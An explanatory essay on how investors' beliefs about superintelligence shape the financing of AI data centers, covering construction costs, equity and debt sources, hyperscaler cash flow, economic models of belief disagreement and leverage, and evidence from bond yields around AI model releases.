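# How investors' beliefs about superintelligence affect spending on AI data centers

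## Who pays for AI data centers

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every task. It does not exist yet, but some investors expect it soon enough to affect the return on money they invest today. Advanced AI runs in data centers, buildings full of specialized computers, which cost more than most AI developers can pay on their own. Investors' beliefs about the future of AI therefore have some influence on how fast companies build it.

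Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many of them rent computing power from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for data centers mostly with cash from their own businesses. They now also rely on capital providers, outsiders who supply equity, loans or guarantees. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) traced the early part of this shift for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

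### What one gigawatt costs

Builders measure the size of large AI data centers by the electricity their equipment can draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the first five one-gigawatt campuses would come online that year.

Most of the money goes into computers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has modeled a typical one-gigawatt site filled with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, each a rack of 72 AI chips. Networking gear connects the racks so thousands of chips can work on one job. Substations lower grid power to a usable voltage, cooling systems remove heat, and fiber-optic cable connects the site to outside networks. For every 100 watts that reach the computers, the site uses about 14 more, largely for cooling.

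Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia, which sells the chips, gave a figure of $50–60 billion. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the 2026 cost of everything except the computers at about $11.3 billion per gigawatt, most of it for power supply, backup power and cooling. Computing equipment accounts for 58% to 75% of the total, depending on the estimate. Companies that build their own power plants have that expense in addition to these amounts.

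The computers are also the part that loses value fastest. To compare assets with different lifespans, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly charge for wear and the cost of capital, which is 24 cents per dollar of servers and networking and 13 cents per dollar of facilities. At an interest rate of 6.5%, these charges equal the payments on loans of about five and eleven years. The whole site then costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That figure would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. On the same inputs, electricity costs about $600 million a year, so misjudging the chips' lifespan by one year can change the yearly cost by more than the entire power bill.

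Nobody knows the right lifetime to assume for AI chips. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites evidence that shortages keep older chips in demand, but that rapid improvement could make them obsolete sooner. Buildings can also become obsolete early if they cannot house the latest chips.

### Where the money comes from

Money for a data center is either equity or debt. Equity buys ownership and carries no promise of repayment. Debt earns interest, and the borrower must repay it before the owners get anything. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, with $3 billion from owners and $7 billion from lenders, a loan-to-value ratio of 70%. If the project fails and the site sells for $6 billion, the owners lose their $3 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. If the site turns out to be worth $15 billion, the owners' stake is worth $8 billion, but the lenders still get only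 their $7 billion and interest. Lenders therefore care mainly about how badly AI could go, while owners also have reason to care about how well it could go.

The simplest source of funding is company cash. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Shareholders ultimately own this money and bear the loss if a data center earns too little. But executives choose the projects, so mainly their belief in AI matters. Shareholders can complain or sell their shares. In February, an analyst described their complaint to Fortune (2026) as "you're investing all our money."

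A company can raise equity by selling new shares to pension funds, mutual funds, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) or the public. The buyers, like existing shareholders, take losses before lenders do, so they must believe that AI will raise profits enough to make up for splitting them among more shares. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that share sales would be timely or cheap enough to pay for data centers. In the second quarter Alphabet raised just under $85 billion by selling shares, and the Bank of England expected other hyperscalers to follow.

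Corporate bonds are loans that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to insurers, pension funds and other investors. The whole company is responsible for repaying them, according to the trade group SFA's *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026), and bondholders lose money only after shareholders do. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors put in orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight, and the 30-year bonds paid just 0.98 percentage points a year more than US government debt. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond at that rate has to believe that Meta will still be paying its debts in 2055, which its advertising business could allow it to do even if its AI projects disappointed.

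Banks also lend, and a bank with a first claim on the site is usually among the last to lose money. It still has to believe that the builder will finish, that the power will be connected and that a tenant or a later lender will repay the loan. A bank may doubt all three when a site is half built and depends on one customer, and Aldasoro and colleagues cite these doubts as reasons why some projects fall outside ordinary bank and bond financing.

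Private credit provides some of these loans. The lenders are investment funds or insurers that negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it matures. They set their own covenants, which are conditions that give the lender rights, such as early repayment, if the borrower breaks them. Private credit funds manage more than $2.2 trillion, up from around $100 billion in 2010, and by January 2026 they had over $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies. The borrower's owners take losses before these lenders do, but the lenders still need to believe that the borrower's income will cover the interest and that the covenants will let them act in time if it does not. On average they charged AI-related borrowers 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers, which suggests that they considered AI an ordinary risk.

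Much of this lending is project finance, in which the lender expects repayment from one project's income and has little or no claim on the sponsor's other assets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) describes the common arrangement. Sponsors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the data center, and supply its equity. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle borrows the rest of the money from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent services the debt. Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity. Some deals add a backstop, a third party's promise to pay if the borrower or tenant does not.

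If such a project fails, the vehicle's owners lose money first and its lenders next. The hyperscaler loses its stake and whatever it has promised in the lease and guarantees. The lenders therefore rely on the tenant and the contract, and need no strong view about AI. Meta financed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a $27 billion venture of this kind with the private credit firm Blue Owl. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the hyperscaler's rent pays for it. BIS staff call this "shadow borrowing". Once a building is finished and earning rent, its owner can also free up money for the next site by selling bonds backed only by that building's income, which is called securitization.

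Lenders have so far preferred to finance the buildings rather than the chips. Slides from Columbia Business School, drawing on Morgan Stanley research from August 2025, show that hyperscalers' own cash goes mostly to computing equipment and debt goes mostly to real estate, covering close to 70% of the cost of the buildings. Most AI debt has a term of more than ten years, which suits the investors who buy it, but a chip may be obsolete in half that time.

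### How much comes from outside

Hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and should reach $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. A forecast in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share at roughly 75%. Quiroz-Gutierrez counts up to $828 billion for 2026, leaving out Oracle but including $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI.

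The hyperscalers' cash from operations has grown more slowly than their capital spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five hyperscalers' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, their combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion even though its operating cash flow over twelve months rose 30% to $148.5 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported in July.

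The table sets Epoch AI's dates beside the companies' third-quarter results, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported them.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow reaches zero on Epoch AI's trend | Actual free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | around mid-2026 | negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | first quarter of 2027 | negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 | positive |
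| Meta | up to $145 billion | third quarter of 2027 | negative |

Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow earlier than the trend implied, in Meta's case by a year. Cash flow is seasonal, so one quarter can mislead, but Alphabet had already had a shortfall. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July that Google was spending more than it made for the first time since its stock market listing. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before any of the other companies' did, and Oracle expects it to stay negative until 2028.

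All of these companies report profits. A company pays for a server up front but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's expected life, so profits can rise while cash runs short. If the server's useful life is shorter than the company assumed, the company will have overstated its profits.

Spending commitments for later years are even larger. Bloomberg calculated in late October 2026 that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including over $1 trillion by Alphabet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). The commitments consist of $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in purchases (IT之家, 2026, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*). Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that have not yet begun and run for up to 30 years. The $3 trillion total is an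 imperfect measure of AI spending because it includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes leases already running and existing debt. The Bank of England, which adds debts to the commitments, puts the total at more than $4 trillion (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

According to the best available estimates, about half the money for AI data centers will come from outside investors and lenders. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028 and that hyperscalers' cash would cover all but $1.5 trillion of it. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* likewise projected that outside financing, mostly debt, would cover about half of a possible $5 trillion over five years. Both figures cover the whole industry, including companies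 with far less cash than the hyperscalers.

The Bank of England's estimate of half now looks more likely to be too low than too high. When the Bank published it, analysts expected hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, they expected over $1 trillion. Borrowing has also exceeded forecasts. In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that about $200 billion of corporate debt would go into data centers through 2028. In November, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone.

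Once spending passes operating cash flow, the share that cash cannot cover grows quickly. If the two start out equal and grow at Epoch AI's rates, 70% a year for spending and 23% for cash flow, the gap is 28% of spending after one year (1 − 1.23/1.70) and 48% after two. Analysts expect spending to grow more slowly. The forecasts in Vanguard's chart show it rising about 40% in 2027, to $1.1 trillion, and then roughly leveling off. If cash flow kept growing at 23%, the gap after the first year would be closer to 13%.

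Even the smaller gap makes outside investors' opinions of AI matter. When hyperscalers could pay for data centers with their own cash, their executives could build on their own judgment of AI. Now a skeptical lender can delay the next data center or make it more expensive by refusing to lend or asking for a higher rate. The companies can also draw down savings, cut dividends and share buybacks, or get suppliers and customers to put up money early, as Oracle plans to do. But JP Morgan estimates that AI chips alone may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, and outsiders who pay for chips have to believe that AI will earn the money back before the chips are obsolete.

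## How a belief about superintelligence changes what an investor will pay

Investors who don't know how AI will turn out usually price a data center by listing possible futures, estimating what the site would be worth in each, and weighting each value by its probability. The sum is the site's expected value. Investors with superintelligence conviction, the belief that superintelligence is likely to come soon enough to affect today's investments, arrive at a higher expected value because they assign more probability to futures in which computing power is worth far more.

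### A data center in two futures

Suppose a data center costs 100. In an ordinary future, where AI is one useful product among many, the data center is worth 80. In a transformed future, where superintelligence does most valuable work and needs computers to do it, it is worth 400. Both values are in today's money and allow for the return the investor could get elsewhere. If p is the probability of the transformed future, the expected value is 80(1 − p) + 400p, or 80 + 320p. That equals the cost of 100 when p is 20/320, or 6.25%.

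A buyer can therefore think superintelligence is unlikely and still invest. Each percentage point of probability they assign to it adds 3.2 to the price they will accept. Someone who puts the probability at 5% will pay at most 96 and so does not invest, while someone who puts it at 20% will pay up to 144 and does.

Now suppose the buyer puts in 40 and borrows the other 60, ignoring interest.

| | Ordinary future | Transformed future |
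|---|---|---|
| Value of the data center | 80 | 400 |
| Lender receives | 60 | 60 |
| Owner keeps | 20 | 340 |

The lender gets 60 either way, so it doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence. The owner still breaks even at a 6.25% probability of superintelligence, but the loan increases both the percentage gain and the percentage loss. An owner who puts the probability at 20% expects a gain of 110% on the 40 invested, compared with 44% without the loan. In the ordinary future, the owner loses half the investment instead of a fifth.

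The 400 is the hardest number to defend, because superintelligence could make today's chips obsolete, governments could tax the profits, or rivals could build so many data centers that rents collapse. If the site were worth only 150 in the transformed future, the break-even probability would be 29%, and if it were worth 1,000, it would be 2.2%. An investor can therefore be right about superintelligence and still lose money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly argues that a technology can transform the economy even though investors put too much capital into it early on. But prices that look too high by ordinary measures may reflect a reasonable bet on growth.

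### Why the most optimistic buyers can set prices

Investors disagree about p, and the economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the market price can reflect the opinion of the optimists rather than the average opinion. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) illustrates his argument with a model in which nobody can sell short. Short selling means borrowing an asset, selling it and buying it back later, which earns a profit if the price falls. Without it, people who think the price is too high can only avoid the asset, so the price depends on the more optimistic investors who remain.

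In the model, investors' estimates of the asset's value are spread evenly from A − D to A + D, where A is the average. R is the discount investors would demand for risk if they all shared the asset equally. As long as D is smaller than R, the price is A − R. Once D is larger, the price is A + D − 2√(DR). If A is 100 and R is 10, the price is 90 when estimates run from 90 to 110. It rises to 100 when they run from 60 to 140, and to 130 when they run from 10 to 190. The average estimate is 100 in all three cases, but in the last one the most optimistic third of investors own the whole asset.

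In the stock market, however, Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis found that shares on which analysts disagreed more had higher returns. If optimists overpay for the shares that people disagree about most, as Miller argued, those shares should have lower returns. Investors may have demanded extra compensation for the uncertainty.

The right to resell can push prices higher still. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) imagined a stock that pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. A dollar next period is worth 75 cents today. Two groups of investors disagree about the odds of a dividend. After a period with no dividend, the first group puts the probability of one next period at one half, and the second group puts it at one third. After a period with a dividend, the first group puts the probability at one third, and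 the second group puts it at three quarters.

If investors had to hold the stock forever, the second group would always value it more, at 1.45 after a period with no dividend and 1.91 after a dividend. But the first group can buy after a period with no dividend, wait for a dividend and then sell to the second group for 1.91. This plan is worth 1.75 to the first group, so it outbids the second. Because the second group can then sell for at least 1.75 after a period with no dividend, the stock is worth more than 1.91 to it after a dividend. The prices at which neither group can gain by further trading are about 1.85 after a period with no dividend and 2.08 after a dividend, both higher than either group thinks the dividends are worth.

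A skeptic might likewise buy AI shares in the hope that the next impressive AI model will attract believers who will pay more for them. Scheinkman and Xiong developed this idea in *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (2003). In their model, two groups of investors see the same news, but each trusts a different part of it too much, so the more optimistic group changes over time. Each change gives the current owners a chance to sell at a profit, and buyers pay more for the shares because they expect to have that chance.

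These models fit some AI assets better than others. Skeptics can sell Nvidia or Oracle shares short, but they have no practical way to bet against a single data center owned by a special-purpose vehicle. The right to resell matters much more for shares that trade every day than for a building with a long lease and few possible buyers. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) studies how the number of tradable shares matters at companies whose insiders cannot yet sell. When few shares are available, a small group of enthusiasts can hold them all. When more are available, investors' opinions must differ more widely before optimists raise the price.

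Supply matters even more for data centers, because companies can build more of them. In the earlier example, estimates run from 10 to 190 and the price is 130. If another unit costs 100 to build, builders profit by adding units. The risk discount grows with supply, and the price falls to 100 when supply reaches 2.25 times its original level. If everyone had held the average opinion, the price would have been 90 and nobody would have added any units. Disagreement about superintelligence can therefore lead to construction that the average investor would not support, even if prices end up looking normal.

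### How borrowing multiplies the optimists' weight

Harrison and Kreps assumed that each group had enough money to buy all the stock. No group of believers in superintelligence has the trillions of dollars that the planned data centers will cost, so they need other people's money.

Suppose believers have 1,000 between them and data centers cost 100 each. They can buy ten with their own money. If lenders supply 60 per data center, the believers need only 40 of their own for each and can buy 25. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a real example of a believer that borrows heavily to invest in AI.

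The price also rises when optimists can borrow more. Scheinkman explains in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* that the price depends on the marginal buyer, the least optimistic investor who still buys. With more borrowing, fewer optimists are needed to buy the whole supply, so the marginal buyer is more optimistic. Geanakoplos (2010), who developed the theory of how borrowing drives prices up and down, worried about so few buyers having so much influence: "What if they are crazy?" He warned that they may pay for projects that later look ridiculous, which is costly if the investment is irreversible. A data center is hard to reverse because its owner cannot resell used chips and concrete for anything near their original cost.

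Geanakoplos's theory also depends on skeptics having no good way to bet against the asset. He argued that credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, let skeptics do so during the mortgage boom and helped cause the crash. Investors can buy similar protection against defaults by large companies that borrow to build data centers, but rarely against defaults by small private borrowers.

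### Which kinds of optimism lenders restrain

Lenders limit how much optimists can buy. Geanakoplos reported that buyers of $2.5 trillion of risky mortgage securities put down an average of about 6% of the price in 2006 and more than 80% in 2009. For each dollar of their own money, buyers could therefore get almost $17 of securities in 2006, but less than $1.25 in 2009. In *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, Simsek (2013) offered an explanation based on what borrowers and lenders disagree about.

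In his model, optimists want to buy an asset but have too little money, so they borrow from pessimists. The asset is the only collateral. If it ends up worth less than the debt, the borrower hands it over and owes nothing more. Both sides know that they disagree, and neither changes its mind. A lender will lend only as much as it expects to get back, based on its own beliefs.

Adding a third future to the data center example shows how this restrains the borrower. In this future, a bust, the site is worth only 30. The borrower promises to repay 60. If the lender thinks a bust has a 20% chance, it expects to receive 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60, or 54, so it lends 54. A borrower who thinks a bust is impossible expects to repay the full 60, which is 11% more than the loan, and may decide to borrow less. A second borrower agrees that a bust has a 20% chance but thinks the transformed future is much more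 likely than the lender does. This borrower expects to repay 54 on average, the same amount as the loan, so the loan seems free.

Simsek showed that the price of the asset, when borrowers choose the loan that suits them best, is:

price = F₀(L) × E₀[s | s < L] + (1 − F₀(L)) × E₁[s | s ≥ L]

Here s is the asset's later value and L is the amount the borrower owes. F₀(L) is the lender's estimate of the probability that the asset will be worth less than L. E₀ is the lender's estimate of the asset's average value in that case, and E₁ is the optimist's estimate of its average value otherwise. The optimist's beliefs appear only in the last term, so they affect the price only through how much the optimist expects the asset to be worth if the borrower does not default.

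In one of Simsek's examples, an asset will be worth between 50 and 150. Pessimists consider bad, normal and good results equally likely, so they value it at 100. Two kinds of optimist both value it at 110. The first kind gives the bad result only a 13% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The second kind agrees with the pessimists that the bad result has a 33% chance, but gives the good one 63% and the normal one only 3%. With a loan that promises to repay 80, the formula gives a price of about 101 for the first kind of optimist and 110 for the second, which means lenders cancel almost all of the first kind's influence on the price but none of the second's.

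Simsek proved that more disagreement raises prices when the added disagreement is about futures in which borrowers repay, and lowers them when it is about defaults. In Miller's theory, by contrast, more disagreement always raises prices.

The result also holds when investors can sell the asset short. A short seller has to leave cash with the asset's owner as security. If the cash is 150 and the asset rises to 400, the short seller can default and leave the owner with only the 150. An owner who thinks such a rise is likely will demand more cash or a higher fee. This makes it hardest for skeptics to bet against the outcome that believers in superintelligence expect.

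### Whether superintelligence is the kind lenders tolerate

In the example with two futures, a belief in superintelligence is the kind of optimism that lenders do not restrain. A higher p makes the transformed future more likely and the ordinary future less likely, but the lender gets its 60 in both. A skeptical lender therefore has no reason to charge a believer more than anyone else.

The match is weaker if the ordinary future is bad enough to cause default. Suppose the tenant is a frontier developer that can pay its full rent only if AI transforms the economy, so the site is worth 50 instead of 80 in the ordinary future. The owner then breaks even if the probability of transformation is 14%, but a lender that advances 55 in return for a promise of 60 breaks even only if it is 50%. The lender will therefore restrain the owner unless a stronger company guarantees the rent.

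Many investors who expect superintelligence soon are also optimistic about the downside, and may think a glut of computing power is almost impossible. A lender who disagrees will charge them for that risk, as in the example of the bust. Lenders may even fear progress, since better chips or more efficient software could make a loan secured on existing computers fail even if superintelligence arrives.

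Simsek's assumption that the lender can claim only the asset fits project finance fairly well, but not a bond backed by all of Meta or Microsoft. Executives at such companies can borrow to act on their own beliefs even if bondholders think the new data centers will lose money. Lenders' doubts about superintelligence therefore limit borrowing least when the tenant or borrower is rich enough to repay even if superintelligence never arrives, and much more when repayment depends on a frontier developer's future growth.

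### Copying others, fear of missing out and the cost of waiting

The investors in Simsek's model never change their beliefs, which may be close to the truth for beliefs about superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question, although the range of their forecasts has narrowed.

Investors do watch each other, however. In the model in *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), each investor has a little private information about a new technology of unknown quality and treats other people's investment as evidence. If their first impressions are too favorable, they can all invest in a technology that turns out to be unproductive. In the data center example, someone who puts p at 5% would not pay 100 for the site. If a rival's purchase persuades that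 person to raise the estimate to 7%, the site seems worth 102.4 and they would pay 100, even if the rival knew nothing special. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one does not need a group of committed believers. It works less well when everyone can see that a few very optimistic people are behind most of the spending.

Some investors may buy without raising their estimates. In *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer modeled people who compete for things in limited supply, such as houses in a good area. If everyone else gets rich, prices rise and those who missed out can afford less. Rational people therefore buy the same risky investments as everyone else, even though this lowers the return they can expect. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo told Stanford GSB's *Research* (2007).

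The break-even probability depends on how useful money is in each future. Compared with keeping 100 in cash, buying the data center loses 20 in the ordinary future and gains 300 in the transformed one. If a dollar is equally useful in both, the break-even probability is 6.25%. If a dollar is twice as useful in the transformed future, because people without AI wealth would be priced out of what they need, the break-even probability falls to 3.2%. If superintelligence instead made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was half as useful, it would rise to 11.8%.

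Laboratory evidence partly supports the idea that comparisons with others matter. Haruvy's *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets* found larger bubbles when participants learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned the lowest. But it suggests a psychological cause: people who see a winner may think of their own result as a loss and take more risks to recover it. The theory of DeMarzo and colleagues also fits individuals better than it fits an insurer that owes its customers fixed sums. A fund manager has a similar motive to the individuals in that theory, because clients might leave for more successful rivals.

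Even a convinced investor may do better to wait. Suppose the investor gives the transformed future a 20% probability and will know in a year which future is coming. Buying now has an expected gain of 44. Waiting, and buying only if the transformed future is coming, has an expected gain of 0.2 × 300, or 60, because the investor avoids the loss of 20 in the ordinary future.

That holds only if latecomers can get the same deal. If rivals have already taken the best sites and customers, the gain from buying late will be smaller than 300. The investor should buy now if waiting would cut that gain to less than 220 at a probability of 20%, or to less than 120 at a probability of 10%. Investors who assign a higher probability are therefore less willing to wait, as well as willing to pay more. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes AI companies as at risk of building either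 more than customers will use or too little, and says that people often overlook the second risk.

A company rarely has to choose between building a whole data center now and putting it all off. It can buy land and arrange power now but delay ordering the computers, which make up most of the cost. However, the company may still not know after a year whether superintelligence is coming, in which case it gains little by waiting.

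### Why catastrophe barely affects the price

Some people who expect superintelligence also think it could kill everyone. This risk has little effect on the financial case for investing in data centers, because a catastrophe that made all wealth worthless would leave investors with nothing whether or not they had put money in.

Suppose an investor gives the ordinary future an 80% chance and superintelligence a 20% chance, but thinks that two thirds of the futures with superintelligence end in catastrophe. The good transformed future then has a chance of about 6.7%. Compared with keeping cash, buying the data center has an expected loss of 0.8 × 20, or 16, in the ordinary future and an expected gain of 0.067 × 300, or 20, in the good one. Buying therefore has a net expected gain of 4, even though the investor thinks there is a 13% chance that everyone will die. Catastrophe affects this calculation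 only by making the good future less likely.

The investor might still worry about making the catastrophe more likely, but one investor's share of the risk is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the $777 billion of capital spending expected from hyperscalers in 2026 raised the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar contributed equally, a $1 billion investment would raise the probability by about 1 in 78,000. An investor who would pay $10 billion to avoid certain death should count this added risk of dying as a cost of about $130,000, or 0.013% of the investment. For humanity as a whole, the same increase amounts to roughly 100,000 expected deaths. The investor may also think that someone else would supply the money anyway, in which case refusing to invest would reduce the risk even less.

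*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people will probably build superintelligent systems because they will be useful. Buyers can charge for that usefulness, but they aren't paid for keeping other people alive. The paper also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which society should spend more on safety as technology advances, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. An investor who cares only about financial returns doesn't have that reason to spend more.

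The argument has limits. Someone who expects the world to end may prefer to spend money now instead of investing it, which would leave less capital for data centers and everything else. Investors may also care about other people, and some refuse to fund what they consider dangerous even when it would be profitable.

Smaller disasters do affect the price, because they leave other investments intact. Suppose that in the transformed future there is a 25% chance that a government closes the data center because of an accident, making it worthless. Its average value in that future falls from 400 to 300, and the break-even probability rises from 6.25% to 9.1%, so the owner has a financial reason to prevent such accidents.

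## What investors and markets appear to believe

An investor who expects superintelligence and one who expects steady growth in business software may both value a data center at more than it costs, so we can't infer from its price why someone paid it. The reason matters because the two investors will react to different news.

People who fund AI have at least four reasons for doing so, and many have more than one.

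| Reason for funding AI | What has to go right | What could make the investor stop |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence conviction | Superintelligence arrives soon, and this investment profits from it | Signs that it is far off or that others will take the profits |
| Ordinary but fast growth | Sales of AI services keep rising | Slower sales or falling rents for computing power |
| A state's strategic aims | The country gains an industry, secure access or influence | A change of policy or a shortage of state money |
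| A creditworthy tenant | The tenant pays its rent until the loan matures | Doubts about the tenant's finances |

Investors' own explanations are unreliable, since anyone who owns AI shares gains when other people become more optimistic. Two tests help to separate belief from salesmanship. The first is whether the statement came before the investment, because a forecast made afterward may be a justification for it. The second is whether the speaker's own money is at risk. Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank and owns much of it, has more to lose if his predictions of superintelligence are wrong than a salaried fund manager would.

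The best test of whether an investor believes in superintelligence is whether the deal would make sense without that belief. In the earlier example, a site costs 100 but is worth only 80 in the ordinary future, so a buyer who plans to keep it must think the transformed future is reasonably likely. If the site were worth 110 in the ordinary future, the purchase would not be evidence of a belief in superintelligence. Buying a 30-year Meta bond also makes sense without that belief, and so does a Gulf state's investment if the state would accept a low return in exchange for an AI industry.

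### A hedge fund that bet on superintelligence

Situational Awareness LP does well on the first two tests. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who argued in a June 2024 essay that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he then turned the essay into an investment thesis. The fund's regulatory filings show that it first sold stakes to investors on November 1, 2024 (*Situational Awareness LP*, 2026). Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

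The fund's trades are harder to interpret. Large investment managers in the United States must disclose their US-listed shares and options every quarter. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $13.68 billion of holdings at the end of March, more than double the total three months earlier. But $8.46 billion of that was put options on almost every major AI chip company. These options gain value when the companies' share prices fall. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the options covered, which is usually far more than the options cost. The fund also bought shares in bitcoin miners that were converting their sites to host AI.

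So a fund whose founder expects superintelligence stood to gain on those options if chip companies' shares fell. The options may have been insurance for its other holdings, or a bet that the profits from AI would go to whoever controls electricity and data center sites. It is unclear which, because the filings omit short sales and many other positions. The fund's investments in bitcoin miners could also pay off without superintelligence, since a miner with a large power connection would profit from ordinary growth in AI.

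The fund's disclosed holdings had grown to $20.3 billion by June 30, with 77% in five positions, according to Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). At the end of July, Roytburg reported that the fund had nearly collapsed.

### Why superintelligence should raise interest rates

One fund's filings reveal little about investors in general. Government bonds are better evidence, because almost every large investor owns them and their payments do not depend directly on AI companies' profits. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone.

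People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be less useful to them then. They would rather borrow and spend some of their future income now. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. In the simplest version of the theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth rate

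Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. The risk of extinction barely affects the choice between a data center and cash, but it matters here because people can spend their money today instead of saving it.

Chow and colleagues define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Suppose people expect growth of 2%, γ is 1, and impatience is zero. The ten-year real interest rate is then 2%. If people come to believe there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in two years and stay there, the rate rises to about 2.9%. With a 50% chance, it rises to about 7.9%. Even a modest belief in explosive growth should therefore be visible in bond prices.

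The economists also checked whether growth and interest rates move together in practice, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Share prices are a worse guide to investors' expectations, because explosive growth would raise companies' future profits but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would eliminate them.

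Earlier that year, the same economists pointed out in their essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

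Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes that rapid growth must raise interest rates, arguing that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI creates products nobody can buy today, such as treatments for aging, people may want to save for them even if they expect to be rich. Interest rates could then stay low.

### How bond yields move when new AI models come out

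The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around the release of new AI models. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields, or annual returns, on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds.

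Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Much of the drop came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each year as in the real list. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced changes as extreme only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For windows of 30 trading days on either side, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yield series forward or backward in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for a drop is therefore fairly good over the six-week windows and weak over the twelve-week ones.

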